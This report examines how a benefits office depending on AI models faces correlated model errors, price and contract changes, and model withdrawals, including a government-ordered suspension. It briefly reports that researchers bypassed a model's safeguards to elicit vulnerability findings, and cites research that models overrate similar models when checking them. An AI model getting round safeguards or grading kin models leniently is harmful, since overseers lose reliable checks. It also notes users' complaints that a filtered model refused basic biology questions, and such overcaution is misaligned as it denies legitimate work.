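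The loss can be small. In one of their examples, with three applicants, it was about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average gain fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, the effect disappears. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

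Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so they cannot lose in quite this way, but an independent second opinion is still valuable. A claimant who appeals gets no real second chance if the same model drafts both decisions. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used the term outcome homogenisation for the general pattern of separate systems repeatedly rejecting the same individuals. They suspected that shared components, such as a common foundation model, make it more likely.

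### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between these two models, so a dependency map would have listed them as independent.

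That measure is less useful for a yes-or-no decision. If two models are both wrong about whether someone qualifies for a benefit, they must have made the same mistake, so the office needs to know how often both are wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges.

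Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran a similar comparison in June with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate at which pairs of models failed together would have predicted only about 2.3%, though 17 is a small number and a few of the failures might come from mistakes in the answer key. An office that plans to use three or more models therefore has to test them all together, because results for each pair can make the group look safer than it is.

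The test closest to the office's work used legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

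### What makes models err alike

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

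A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they seem to share a larger proportion of them.

Goel and colleagues also found that models are lenient when judging models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. An office that uses one model to check the decisions of a similar one could therefore rate those decisions too highly.

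Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven AI models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the rest matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, but whether the two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

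The provider may still matter. At most four of those 21 pairs can have shared one, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the larger datasets do show one. Kim and colleagues found that, with accuracy held constant, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Chen found an average correlation between errors of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on one set of questions, and a smaller gap on a harder set. Buying from a second provider probably helps a little, but much less than one would expect from the different names.

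Ross and colleagues also put AI traders into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price got closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of only random traders. The researchers planted that commentary, but an honest mistake in official guidance could similarly mislead 50 benefits offices if they all give the guidance to their AI.

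The simulation had only one asset, while real markets have many that affect one another. It also left out traders who notice a mispricing and profit from correcting it. Because each simulated market contained copies of a single model reading one misleading source, the price swings don't show that different models would be misled together.

Part of the similarity appears late in training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models from ten developers before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The models chose between pairs of invented job applicants in 76 occupations. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of this increase is welcome, because the models had become better at recognising relevant skills and so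 agreed about who had them. But eight of the ten had also become less likely to choose older applicants.

Models can also inherit faults from one another through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models distilled from a common teacher shared more weaknesses than the models they were built from. Vendors rarely say whose outputs they trained on, so the office is unlikely to learn this from documents.

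### A test on 1,000 claims

The office can measure shared errors directly, provided it has access to both models:

1. Draw 1,000 past claims at random. Claims that went to appeal are a poor sample, because few people appeal when the office pays them by mistake.
2. Ask experienced caseworkers to decide each claim without seeing the AI's draft. At $12.50 a claim, this costs $12,500, or twice that if two people decide each one separately.
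3. Run the same claims through the current model and the proposed checking model, using the versions and instructions that the office would use in practice.
4. Count each model's errors and the claims that both got wrong. As with outages, the comparison is with the product of the separate rates.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the current model is wrong on 60 and the checking model on 50. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 3 claims, but the office finds 15 that both got wrong.

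| | Checking model right | Checking model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 905 | 35 | 940 |
| Current model wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 25 per 1,000, but even 8 is well above 3.

At 8,000 claims a day, the current model makes 480 errors. If the office sent a caseworker every claim on which the two models disagreed, it would catch 360 of them and miss 120. If the models' errors were independent, it would miss only 24. The models would disagree on 640 claims a day, and reviewing those claims would take 32 more caseworkers, at a cost of $8,000. If the checking model costs as much as the current one, it adds $4,000, for a total of $12,000, or about $33 for each error caught. That may well be worth it when the error would leave someone without rent money, but the office should compare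 it with the price of a more accurate model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula behind this trade-off:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is about 0.23 in the office's test. Suppose the office found a checking model with half that correlation but 80 errors instead of 50. The two models would still be wrong together on about 12 claims, only slightly fewer than the current 15.

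Gorbett and colleagues saw the same thing when they tested pairs of 15 openly available models on true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another method of reading the models' judgements. When choosing a checking model, the office should weigh accuracy at least as heavily as independence.

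Between full tests, the office can use a method from the same paper to find some shared errors without needing caseworkers to decide any claims. The office asks each model whether a claimant qualifies and, in a separate request, whether the same claimant fails to qualify. If a model answers yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. If both models do this on the same claim, they share an error. The number of shared errors found this way is a minimum, because a model that is consistently wrong about four-weekly pay gives answers that don't contradict each other.

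### When the cases are simply hard

Two unrelated models will both tend to fail on claims that are hard for anyone, so finding 15 shared errors when three are expected by chance does not prove that the models have the same blind spots. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims come with incomplete or conflicting evidence. The current model gets 52 of these and 8 of the other 800 wrong, and the checking model gets 40 and 10 wrong. Multiplying the two error rates within each group by the number of claims in that group gives an expected 10.4 shared errors among the hard claims and 0.1 among the rest. The office found 15, which is not clearly more than the 10.5 now expected by chance.

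In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this kind of correction to leaderboard data like that of Kim and colleagues. Much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. This seriously challenges the headline figures, although Goel and colleagues had found models only slightly more alike on harder questions.

Jo and colleagues point out a weakness in the correction. They had to infer which questions were hard from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction hides what it was meant to measure. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. From the larger, more varied collection, they concluded that some monoculture was real, because models from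 the same developers or training pipelines still clustered together.

The office can get around this problem, as leaderboards usually cannot, by using its own staff's experience to judge difficulty, for instance how long a claim took or whether two caseworkers disagreed about it. Whatever the cause, 15 wrong decisions per 1,000 would get past both models, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the shared errors are mostly on claims that caseworkers also find hard, a third model is unlikely to help, and the office should send such claims to people from the start. If they are on claims that caseworkers find easy, as with four-weekly pay, a clearer instruction or a different model may fix them.

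### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 result, now thinks critics of monoculture have overstated their case. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people also make the same mistakes. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with a foreign accent. The office's 100 caseworkers presumably trained on the same manual, so they could all misread a rule in the same way.

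When offices share a model, one repair can also correct a fault in all of them. Suppose the four-weekly pay fault goes unnoticed for ten working days in all 50 offices, which produces 40,000 wrong refusals. If the offices had used ten different models, five offices to each, and only one model had the fault, there would have been 4,000. But if each of the ten models had its own equally bad fault, the total would again be 40,000, and somebody would have to find and correct ten faults instead of one. In this example, using different models does not lower the average number of errors, but it makes them less likely to all arrive in the same fortnight, which matters a great deal to an appeals tribunal with a fixed number of judges.

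Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. Simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support this. When 20 firms used a variety of models and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. But when each firm could make only one hire, firms made the best hires with the newest models, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. Applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model.

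This argument is much weaker for benefits, because most benefits should be paid to everyone who meets the conditions, so wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when each decision depends on a fixed threshold, a person has a better chance of being accepted somewhere if the decision-makers use different algorithms. The same reasoning applies to a claimant who appeals a refusal.

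They also argue that one shared system could combine many algorithms and match or beat a diverse market. In their simulations of hiring, a combined ranking did best, separate rankings came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. But the simulated algorithms made independent errors. With real models, the vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model, and Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best one where answers could be checked. The argument is sound in principle, but it requires models that fail on different cases, and such models seem to be scarce. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far training could reduce the errors that accurate models share.

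Offices that share a model may still make different errors, because each can write its own instructions or fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own cases. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. Bone and colleagues' results show that further training can make models more alike, and if 50 offices fine-tuned on the same ministry's archive, their models would all learn the same past mistakes. The office can test this by running the 1,000 claims through one model twice, once with its own instructions and once with a neighbouring office's. It should repeat the test whenever a provider replaces a model, since two models that made different mistakes last year may make the same ones after an update.

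## Working out the damage from a price rise or a change of terms

The benefits office can also lose a service that works well if it can no longer afford it. Providers mostly charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. They can raise the price of a token, count more tokens in the same text, include less use in a subscription or limit how much a customer may use. Customers ran into versions of all four in 2026, even as the average price of a token fell by about half from its peak.

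### Why prices jump without ill will

New services often start out cheap. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, put the value of a $200 ChatGPT subscription at up to $14,000 in API prices. A customer who had built a working process on the subscription and then had to pay by the token could therefore see the bill rise as much as 70-fold, though few customers can have used that much. The ratio compares two of OpenAI's own prices, so it doesn't measure a loss.

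A flat fee works when light users pay for heavy ones. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, a research firm's advice to buyers, explains that AI agents upset this balance because they can consume far more than any person. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, had this problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. A customer could pay the same for a quick question as for several hours of unattended programming, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost.

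Computing capacity was scarce as well. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, on their flat-rate plans, though they could still pay by the token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools. Investors add to the pressure. Tangermann cites an estimate by Gartner, another research firm, that AI companies would need close to $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2029 to cover their spending on data centres.

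### How a buyer loses its bargaining power

Before it signs a contract, the office can make several software firms compete for its business. Afterwards it connects the chosen product to its records, writes instructions for the model, trains its caseworkers and tests the results on old claims. Most of that work would be of little use with another supplier. The office now has more to lose by leaving, so the supplier can ask for more at the next renewal, even if it hadn't planned to. Economists call this hold-up, and Oliver Williamson, among others, made it central to the study of contracts.

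In a 2007 survey of research on switching costs, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer described a common result as "bargains-then-ripoffs". Suppliers compete hard for new customers because they expect to earn more from them later, so low early prices partly compensate for high later ones. If the office paid $0.50 a claim for a year when a sustainable price would have been $0.75, it saved $500,000 on two million claims. A company could put that money aside, but a public office often has to return unspent money, so it would have nothing saved when the price went up.

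The evidence on how firmly AI customers are locked in is mixed. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Phillips (2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*) that spending on AI models is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move to another provider when a new model appears. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, switched its main supplier from Anthropic to OpenAI within six months, according to Parekh. But Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. The ability of such large customers to switch is weak evidence that an office with no programmers could do the same.

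*AI bill shock*, by the consultancy Analysys Mason, points out that some AI tools also work best, or only, with particular models. Even an upgrade from the same provider can take work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the model took instructions more literally than earlier ones and advised users to adjust their instructions. The benefits office would then have to repeat its tests on past claims.

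### The new terms of 2026

On 1 June 2026 GitHub replaced Copilot's monthly allowance of requests with credits that run down with every token. The Business plan still cost $19 per user per month and the Enterprise plan $39, and each included credits equal in value to its price. For the first three months GitHub raised the credits to $30 and $70. When that offer ended, the included use fell by 37% and 44%, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). A team on the Business plan that used $24 of credits per person in both August and September went from $6 per person under its allowance to $5 over.

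The loss of a fallback mattered more for continuity than the smaller allowance did. Before the change, customers who used up their allowance could carry on with a cheaper model. GitHub removed that option, so when the credits run out, a setting that an administrator may never have looked at determines whether the company pays extra or its agents stop. GitHub had also paused online sales of the Business plan to new customers in the spring, and its notice of 28 August still described the reopening as an upcoming change (GitHub, 2026).

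Anthropic's new terms were a bigger change for some large customers. The Claude Enterprise plan used to cost up to $200 per user per month, including a set amount of use. It now costs $20 per user, plus a charge for every token. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users* reports one adviser's view that this could triple some customers' costs, though his firm makes its money negotiating such contracts. CFOtech Australia reports that customers must also commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use, and pay it even if they use less.

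Forrester dates the change to May 2026, but Anthropic told Gizmodo that it had introduced the new pricing in November 2025, and an archived support page listed it by January. Many customers noticed only when their old contracts expired. A threat model should therefore record the office's contract renewal date as well as the supplier's announcements.

Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says that prices may change at the company's discretion. Customers who sign up online generally pay in advance, and when the shared balance reaches zero, the whole organisation loses the service until someone with the right permission buys more credit. This comes close to the hard cut-off of a prepaid mobile phone, which Analysys Mason writes that AI services lack. If the office's software firm paid this way and bought enough credit for 20 working days, a doubled price would use it up in ten,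 and the caseworkers would face an outage that no status page reported.

Growth in use can also trigger a price rise. Companies that commit to spending millions of dollars a year typically get about 15% off. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once a customer has used up what it bought. Parekh calculates that losing the 15% discount raises the price of further tokens by about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). OpenAI gives customers the rest of that month and the next to negotiate. A benefits agency with such a contract could use up its discounted tokens early in a recession and then pay more per claim while claims were rising.

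A bill can rise even if the published price stays the same. Opus 4.7 cost as much per token as Opus 4.6 but had a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic estimated that the same text would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted 1.46 times as many on one text. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, compared more than a million requests from OpenRouter customers who had moved to the new model. For prompts longer than 2,000 tokens, costs rose by 12% to 27%. This was less than the increase in tokens, because customers pay only a tenth of the normal price for text the provider has stored from an earlier request. Short prompts became slightly cheaper because the new model answered them more briefly.

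If the software firm passed on the whole of a 27% increase, the cost of a claim would rise from $0.50 to about $0.64, and the office would pay about $1,100 more a day. The office could avoid this by staying on the old model, but only until the provider retired it.

### Price per token and total spending

The office's AI bill is the product of three numbers:

daily spending = claims × tokens per claim × price per token

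Suppose a claim takes 250,000 tokens at an average of $2 per million, which gives the present cost of $0.50. The software firm then adds an agent that looks for missing documents and checks its own work, which raises the total to a million tokens per claim. Even if the price per token halves, the cost of a claim doubles to $1.00. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, warns companies not to assume that buying access to AI gives them control over its cost.

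Uber overspent on AI coding tools in 2026 mainly because of the number of tokens it used. The company encouraged its engineers to use the tools and ranked teams by how much they used. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber spent its full-year budget for them in four months, which is about three times the planned rate. "I'm back to the drawing board", its chief technology officer said (Bratton, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026), and by August it had also reduced its cost per token (Fortune, 2026).

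Uber could cut back its AI use without obvious harm, since its chief operating officer had already found it hard to connect the extra use with better products. The benefits office has less room to cut back, because it can't choose to receive fewer claims.

A model that is expensive per token can still be the cheapest for a task. The investor Tunguz calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than the smaller Sonnet but needed 76% fewer tokens for the same result, so a task that cost $1 with Sonnet cost $0.40 with Opus. The cost per decided claim, including the cost of correcting wrong decisions, is therefore more useful to track than the price per token.

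### What the office could afford

On labour costs alone, the price could rise 25-fold, from $0.50 to $12.50 a claim, before people became cheaper. But this assumes that trained caseworkers are available. If the office could recruit and train 20 a month, it would take 20 months to add the extra 400.

The budget would run out much sooner. Caseworkers and AI together cost the office $29,000 a day. If that total is fixed, every extra dollar for AI comes out of the staff budget.

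| Price per automated claim | AI cost a day | Caseworkers the office can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $4,000 | 100 |
| $1.00 | $8,000 | 84 |
| $2.50 | $20,000 | 36 |
| $3.63 | $29,000 | 0 |
| $12.50 | $100,000 | Beyond the budget |

If the price of AI doubled, the office would have to cut 16 caseworkers. At a little over seven times the present price, AI would take the whole budget and leave nobody to decide the 2,000 harder claims. Even the smaller cut would leave fewer people to cover the next outage and make the office depend more on the supplier that had just raised its price. Managers who look only at the number of decisions may still think it a good trade, because 16 caseworkers decide 320 claims a day and their pay would buy 4,000 automated decisions.

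Cutting staff also takes months. Until then, at $1.00 a claim, the office could buy only 4,000 automated decisions a day, and the other 4,000 claims that arrived each day would join the backlog. After 60 working days, 240,000 claims would be waiting. If emergency money then paid for 8,800 decisions a day, 10% more than the daily intake, the backlog would take 300 working days to clear.

A tighter usage limit does similar damage, and paying more may not fix it. If the provider accepted only 7,200 claims a day, the backlog would grow by 800 a day however much the office was willing to pay.

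Now suppose a rival charges $0.60 a claim and moving to it would cost $400,000. The time needed to recover that cost is

D = S ÷ (N × (p − r))

where S is the switching cost, N the number of automated claims a day, p the current supplier's price and r the rival's. With p at $1.00, the office saves $3,200 a day and recovers its money in 125 working days, or about six months.

The same formula shows how much a supplier can charge before the office has a reason to leave. If the office must recover the cost of switching within one year of 250 working days, the limit is $0.60 + $400,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = $0.80. If it can wait two years, the limit is $0.70. A supplier can therefore charge more to an institution that has to justify every expense within one budget year than to one that can plan further ahead.

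These calculations assume that the price gap lasts. If the current supplier cut its price to $0.60 after the office had been with the rival for 60 days, the office would have saved $192,000, less than half of what the move cost. A credible alternative can be useful even if the office never moves, because a supplier that knows its customer could leave has a reason to lower its price first.

Before switching, the office should look for savings with its current supplier. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for batched requests that don't need an immediate answer. A claimant can wait until the next day for a decision, so the discount could cancel out a doubling of the price if the software firm used the batch service and passed on the saving. The same price list adds 10% for keeping the work inside the United States, which a public body may have to pay.

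### The evidence that prices are falling

Anyone who tells a finance ministry to prepare for higher AI prices has to explain why the published indexes show prices falling. Phillips reported in October that an index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% since late May, from $2.07 per million tokens to less than $1. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% since February. Kharazian found a further drop of 21% in the month before his November report.

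These indexes measure what customers pay on average, so they also fall when customers move to weaker models. Part of the decline comes from agents, which reuse a lot of cheap stored text. The office would not get the full saving if it kept the same model and sent the same claims.

Claude Opus 4.1 has a list price of $15 per million input tokens, and the newer, more capable Opus 5.5 costs $4, or 73% less. Anthropic notes that Opus models since 4.7 may count up to 35% more tokens in the same text, which would raise the effective price of Opus 5.5 to as much as $5.40, still 64% less than Opus 4.1. Buyers who always want the top model have gained less, because Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at $10.

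Competition is driving much of this. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Yet the article also reports that businesses paid an average of $0.90 per million tokens at Anthropic and $0.48 at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's price had been nearly double all year. The two companies sell different mixes of models, so the gap is not purely a difference in price. Still, such a lasting gap would be hard to explain if buyers treated tokens as interchangeable.

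Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, also limit prices. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models, but that matters little to the office if last year's models could already read its forms. Several companies can host the same open model, so none of them can raise the price very far alone. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) describes customers switching in June to save money, although Roytburg found that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models.

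An institution could also run such a model on its own machines, which would protect it from changes in token prices. Analysys Mason warns that the institution would have to pay for the hardware upfront, maintain it and perhaps accept slower answers.

The price cuts may not last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concluded that the industry was selling below cost. The two trends alone can't prove that, since newer chips and better software process more tokens per hour. Parekh also reports that Anthropic told a business partner it had a gross margin of about 75% on its existing models. But if chip rents keep rising, providers will have less room to cut prices further.

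The office should probably plan for the price to fall over several years but still prepare for it to double suddenly at one renewal. The average price across thousands of customers can fall every month while a few of them pay more because they lose a discount, exceed an allowance or have their old plan withdrawn.

### When a price rise becomes systemic

Most price rises hit customers at different times because their contracts end on different dates. Most customers can also pay more, use less or switch suppliers. A whole sector is in danger when many of its buyers face the rise at once, have fixed budgets and can't go back to doing the work by hand.

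For 50 benefits offices, a doubling of the AI's price would cost $200,000 a day, or $50 million a year. If they all tried to replace the AI with people, they would be competing for 20,000 new caseworkers, and the estimate of $12.50 a claim would no longer be realistic. Paying the higher price would cost far less than hiring those caseworkers, and a finance ministry could probably find $50 million, so a price rise is easier to remedy than an outage in this respect. But if the emergency money took 60 working days to arrive, the offices could have 12 million unpaid claimants by then.

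A rival supplier offers less protection if the price rise comes from a cost that all providers share, such as chips or electricity. The rival's $0.60 could become $1.20 in the same month, and the office would have spent $400,000 to avoid one price rise only to face another. A change of terms can also spread. Forrester describes OpenAI and Google as also charging according to use, so a customer who leaves one provider because it abolished flat fees may not find them at the next. The threat model should therefore include a case in which every provider's price doubles at the same time.

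Governments can themselves cause many offices to face new terms at once. If the ministry negotiates one contract for all 50 offices, it will probably get a better price than any of them could alone, but any new terms will then apply to all 50 on the same day. Separate contracts with staggered end dates would avoid this, but the ministry would lose some bargaining power.

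## Preparing for a supplier that withdraws a product or goes bankrupt

Besides facing higher prices, the benefits office can lose a service for months or permanently. A supplier may retire an old model on schedule, drop a product for business reasons, or become insolvent (unable to pay its debts). A government may also order a model's removal. These events differ mainly in how much warning the office gets and how much of its own work it can reuse.

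| What happens | Usual notice | What the office keeps | What it must rebuild or retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | 60 days to six months for most models, sometimes two weeks | Its records, instructions and test claims | Instructions and accuracy on the new model, and any fine-tuning |
| Business decision to drop a product | Whatever the contract promises, often a few months | Its records and test claims | Perhaps the whole connection to a new supplier |
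| Legal order | Hours | Everything except the model | A substitute at once, then the original if it returns |
| Insolvency | From none to a few weeks | Its records, if it can get them out in time | Everything the supplier ran |

### Retired models and dropped products

Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). Claude Opus 4.5 gets exactly 60, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027, after which requests for it will fail. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, three for specialised versions and perhaps only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster removal. But on 14 October it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months. One complaint on the OpenAI Developer Community forum was that the shutdown came "without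 required notice". People who use a model through ChatGPT can get even less warning. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

Companies that resell models often set their own dates for withdrawing them. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives six months' notice for most new models and 45 days for others, Databricks gives 30 or 90 days, and DigitalOcean sends its first notice 14 days before withdrawal. Microsoft gives American government customers at least 60 days. The notice goes to whoever holds the account, so the benefits office would rely on its software firm to pass it on. Some firms do this well. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told customers which of their automated tasks would fail and which models to use instead.

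Sixty days' notice is about 43 working days. Suppose the software firm takes 10 days to tell the office and 15 to adapt its product, and the office needs 20 to test the new model and correct its instructions. That makes 45 working days, so the old model stops two days before the new one is ready, and 16,000 claims pile up. The office can reuse the 1,000 past claims that its caseworkers decided for the earlier test, so it does not have to spend another $12,500 on getting correct answers. It should expect to repeat this work often, because Anthropic's tentative retirement dates for its newest models are only a year after their release.

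When a supplier withdraws a model, its customers also lose any fine-tuned versions of it. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training. An office could therefore still have its training data but be unable to repeat the training with the same supplier. Smaller changes can break software too. In October Anthropic removed "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and the newest version of its API now returns an error for requests that include it.

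Microsoft upgrades some customers to a replacement automatically. This avoids an outage, but a model the office has never tested then starts deciding claims. According to baeke.info (2026), a technology news site, customers can refuse the upgrade, but their service then stops on the retirement date. Replacements typically reach Microsoft's standard regional service only about two weeks before the old model is retired, so an office that must keep its data in one region may have very little time to test them.

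Once AWS has scheduled a model for retirement, existing customers may lose access to it after 15 days without using it. A backup saved for emergencies could therefore become unavailable months before its published end date. The office's short test claims, which it sends to measure outages, would help prevent this.

A company that drops a product for business reasons may leave its customers no successor to move to. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports that Amazon was cutting back several of its own models to concentrate on a new one, with some due to end in September 2026. OpenAI gave about six months' notice before the November shutdown of Agent Builder, a tool for assembling AI agents. If the benefits office's software firm left the market, the office would have to switch and pay most of the cost itself.

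### The order of 12 June 2026

Customers had been using Claude Fable 5 for three days when they lost access to it. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told the US government.

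Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed. At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

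Buying the model through another company did not protect customers. AWS withdrew it in all its regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and GitHub (2026) removed it from Copilot the same day. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

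The other Claude models stayed available, so most customers had an obvious substitute in Opus 4.8. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged the immediate damage limited because the model was so new. It told affected companies to decide task by task which other model was good enough, pause work that could not tolerate a change in quality, and return some tasks to people. It also warned that most contracts did not provide for a suspension by a government. A substitute from the same provider can also fail. On 23 June, several of the remaining Claude models began returning errors, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

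Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

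The restored service behaved differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new filter succeeds more than 99% of the time in blocking the technique Amazon found, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology. An office that decides disability claims would have to check whether medical evidence triggered such filters before resuming use of the model.

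If the benefits office had depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute, it would have lost 12 working days. With 8,000 automated claims arriving each day, 96,000 would have been waiting on 1 July. Working at 10% above its normal daily rate, the office would have needed 120 working days, or nearly six months, to clear them.

Officials acted deliberately and were worried about hostile users, so the trigger belongs partly to the study of misuse. But their aim was to keep a powerful model from foreigners, and disrupting ordinary work was a side effect. The harm to American customers was structural. The order did not cover them, but they lost the model because they shared a service with people it did cover, and the service had no way to separate the two groups.

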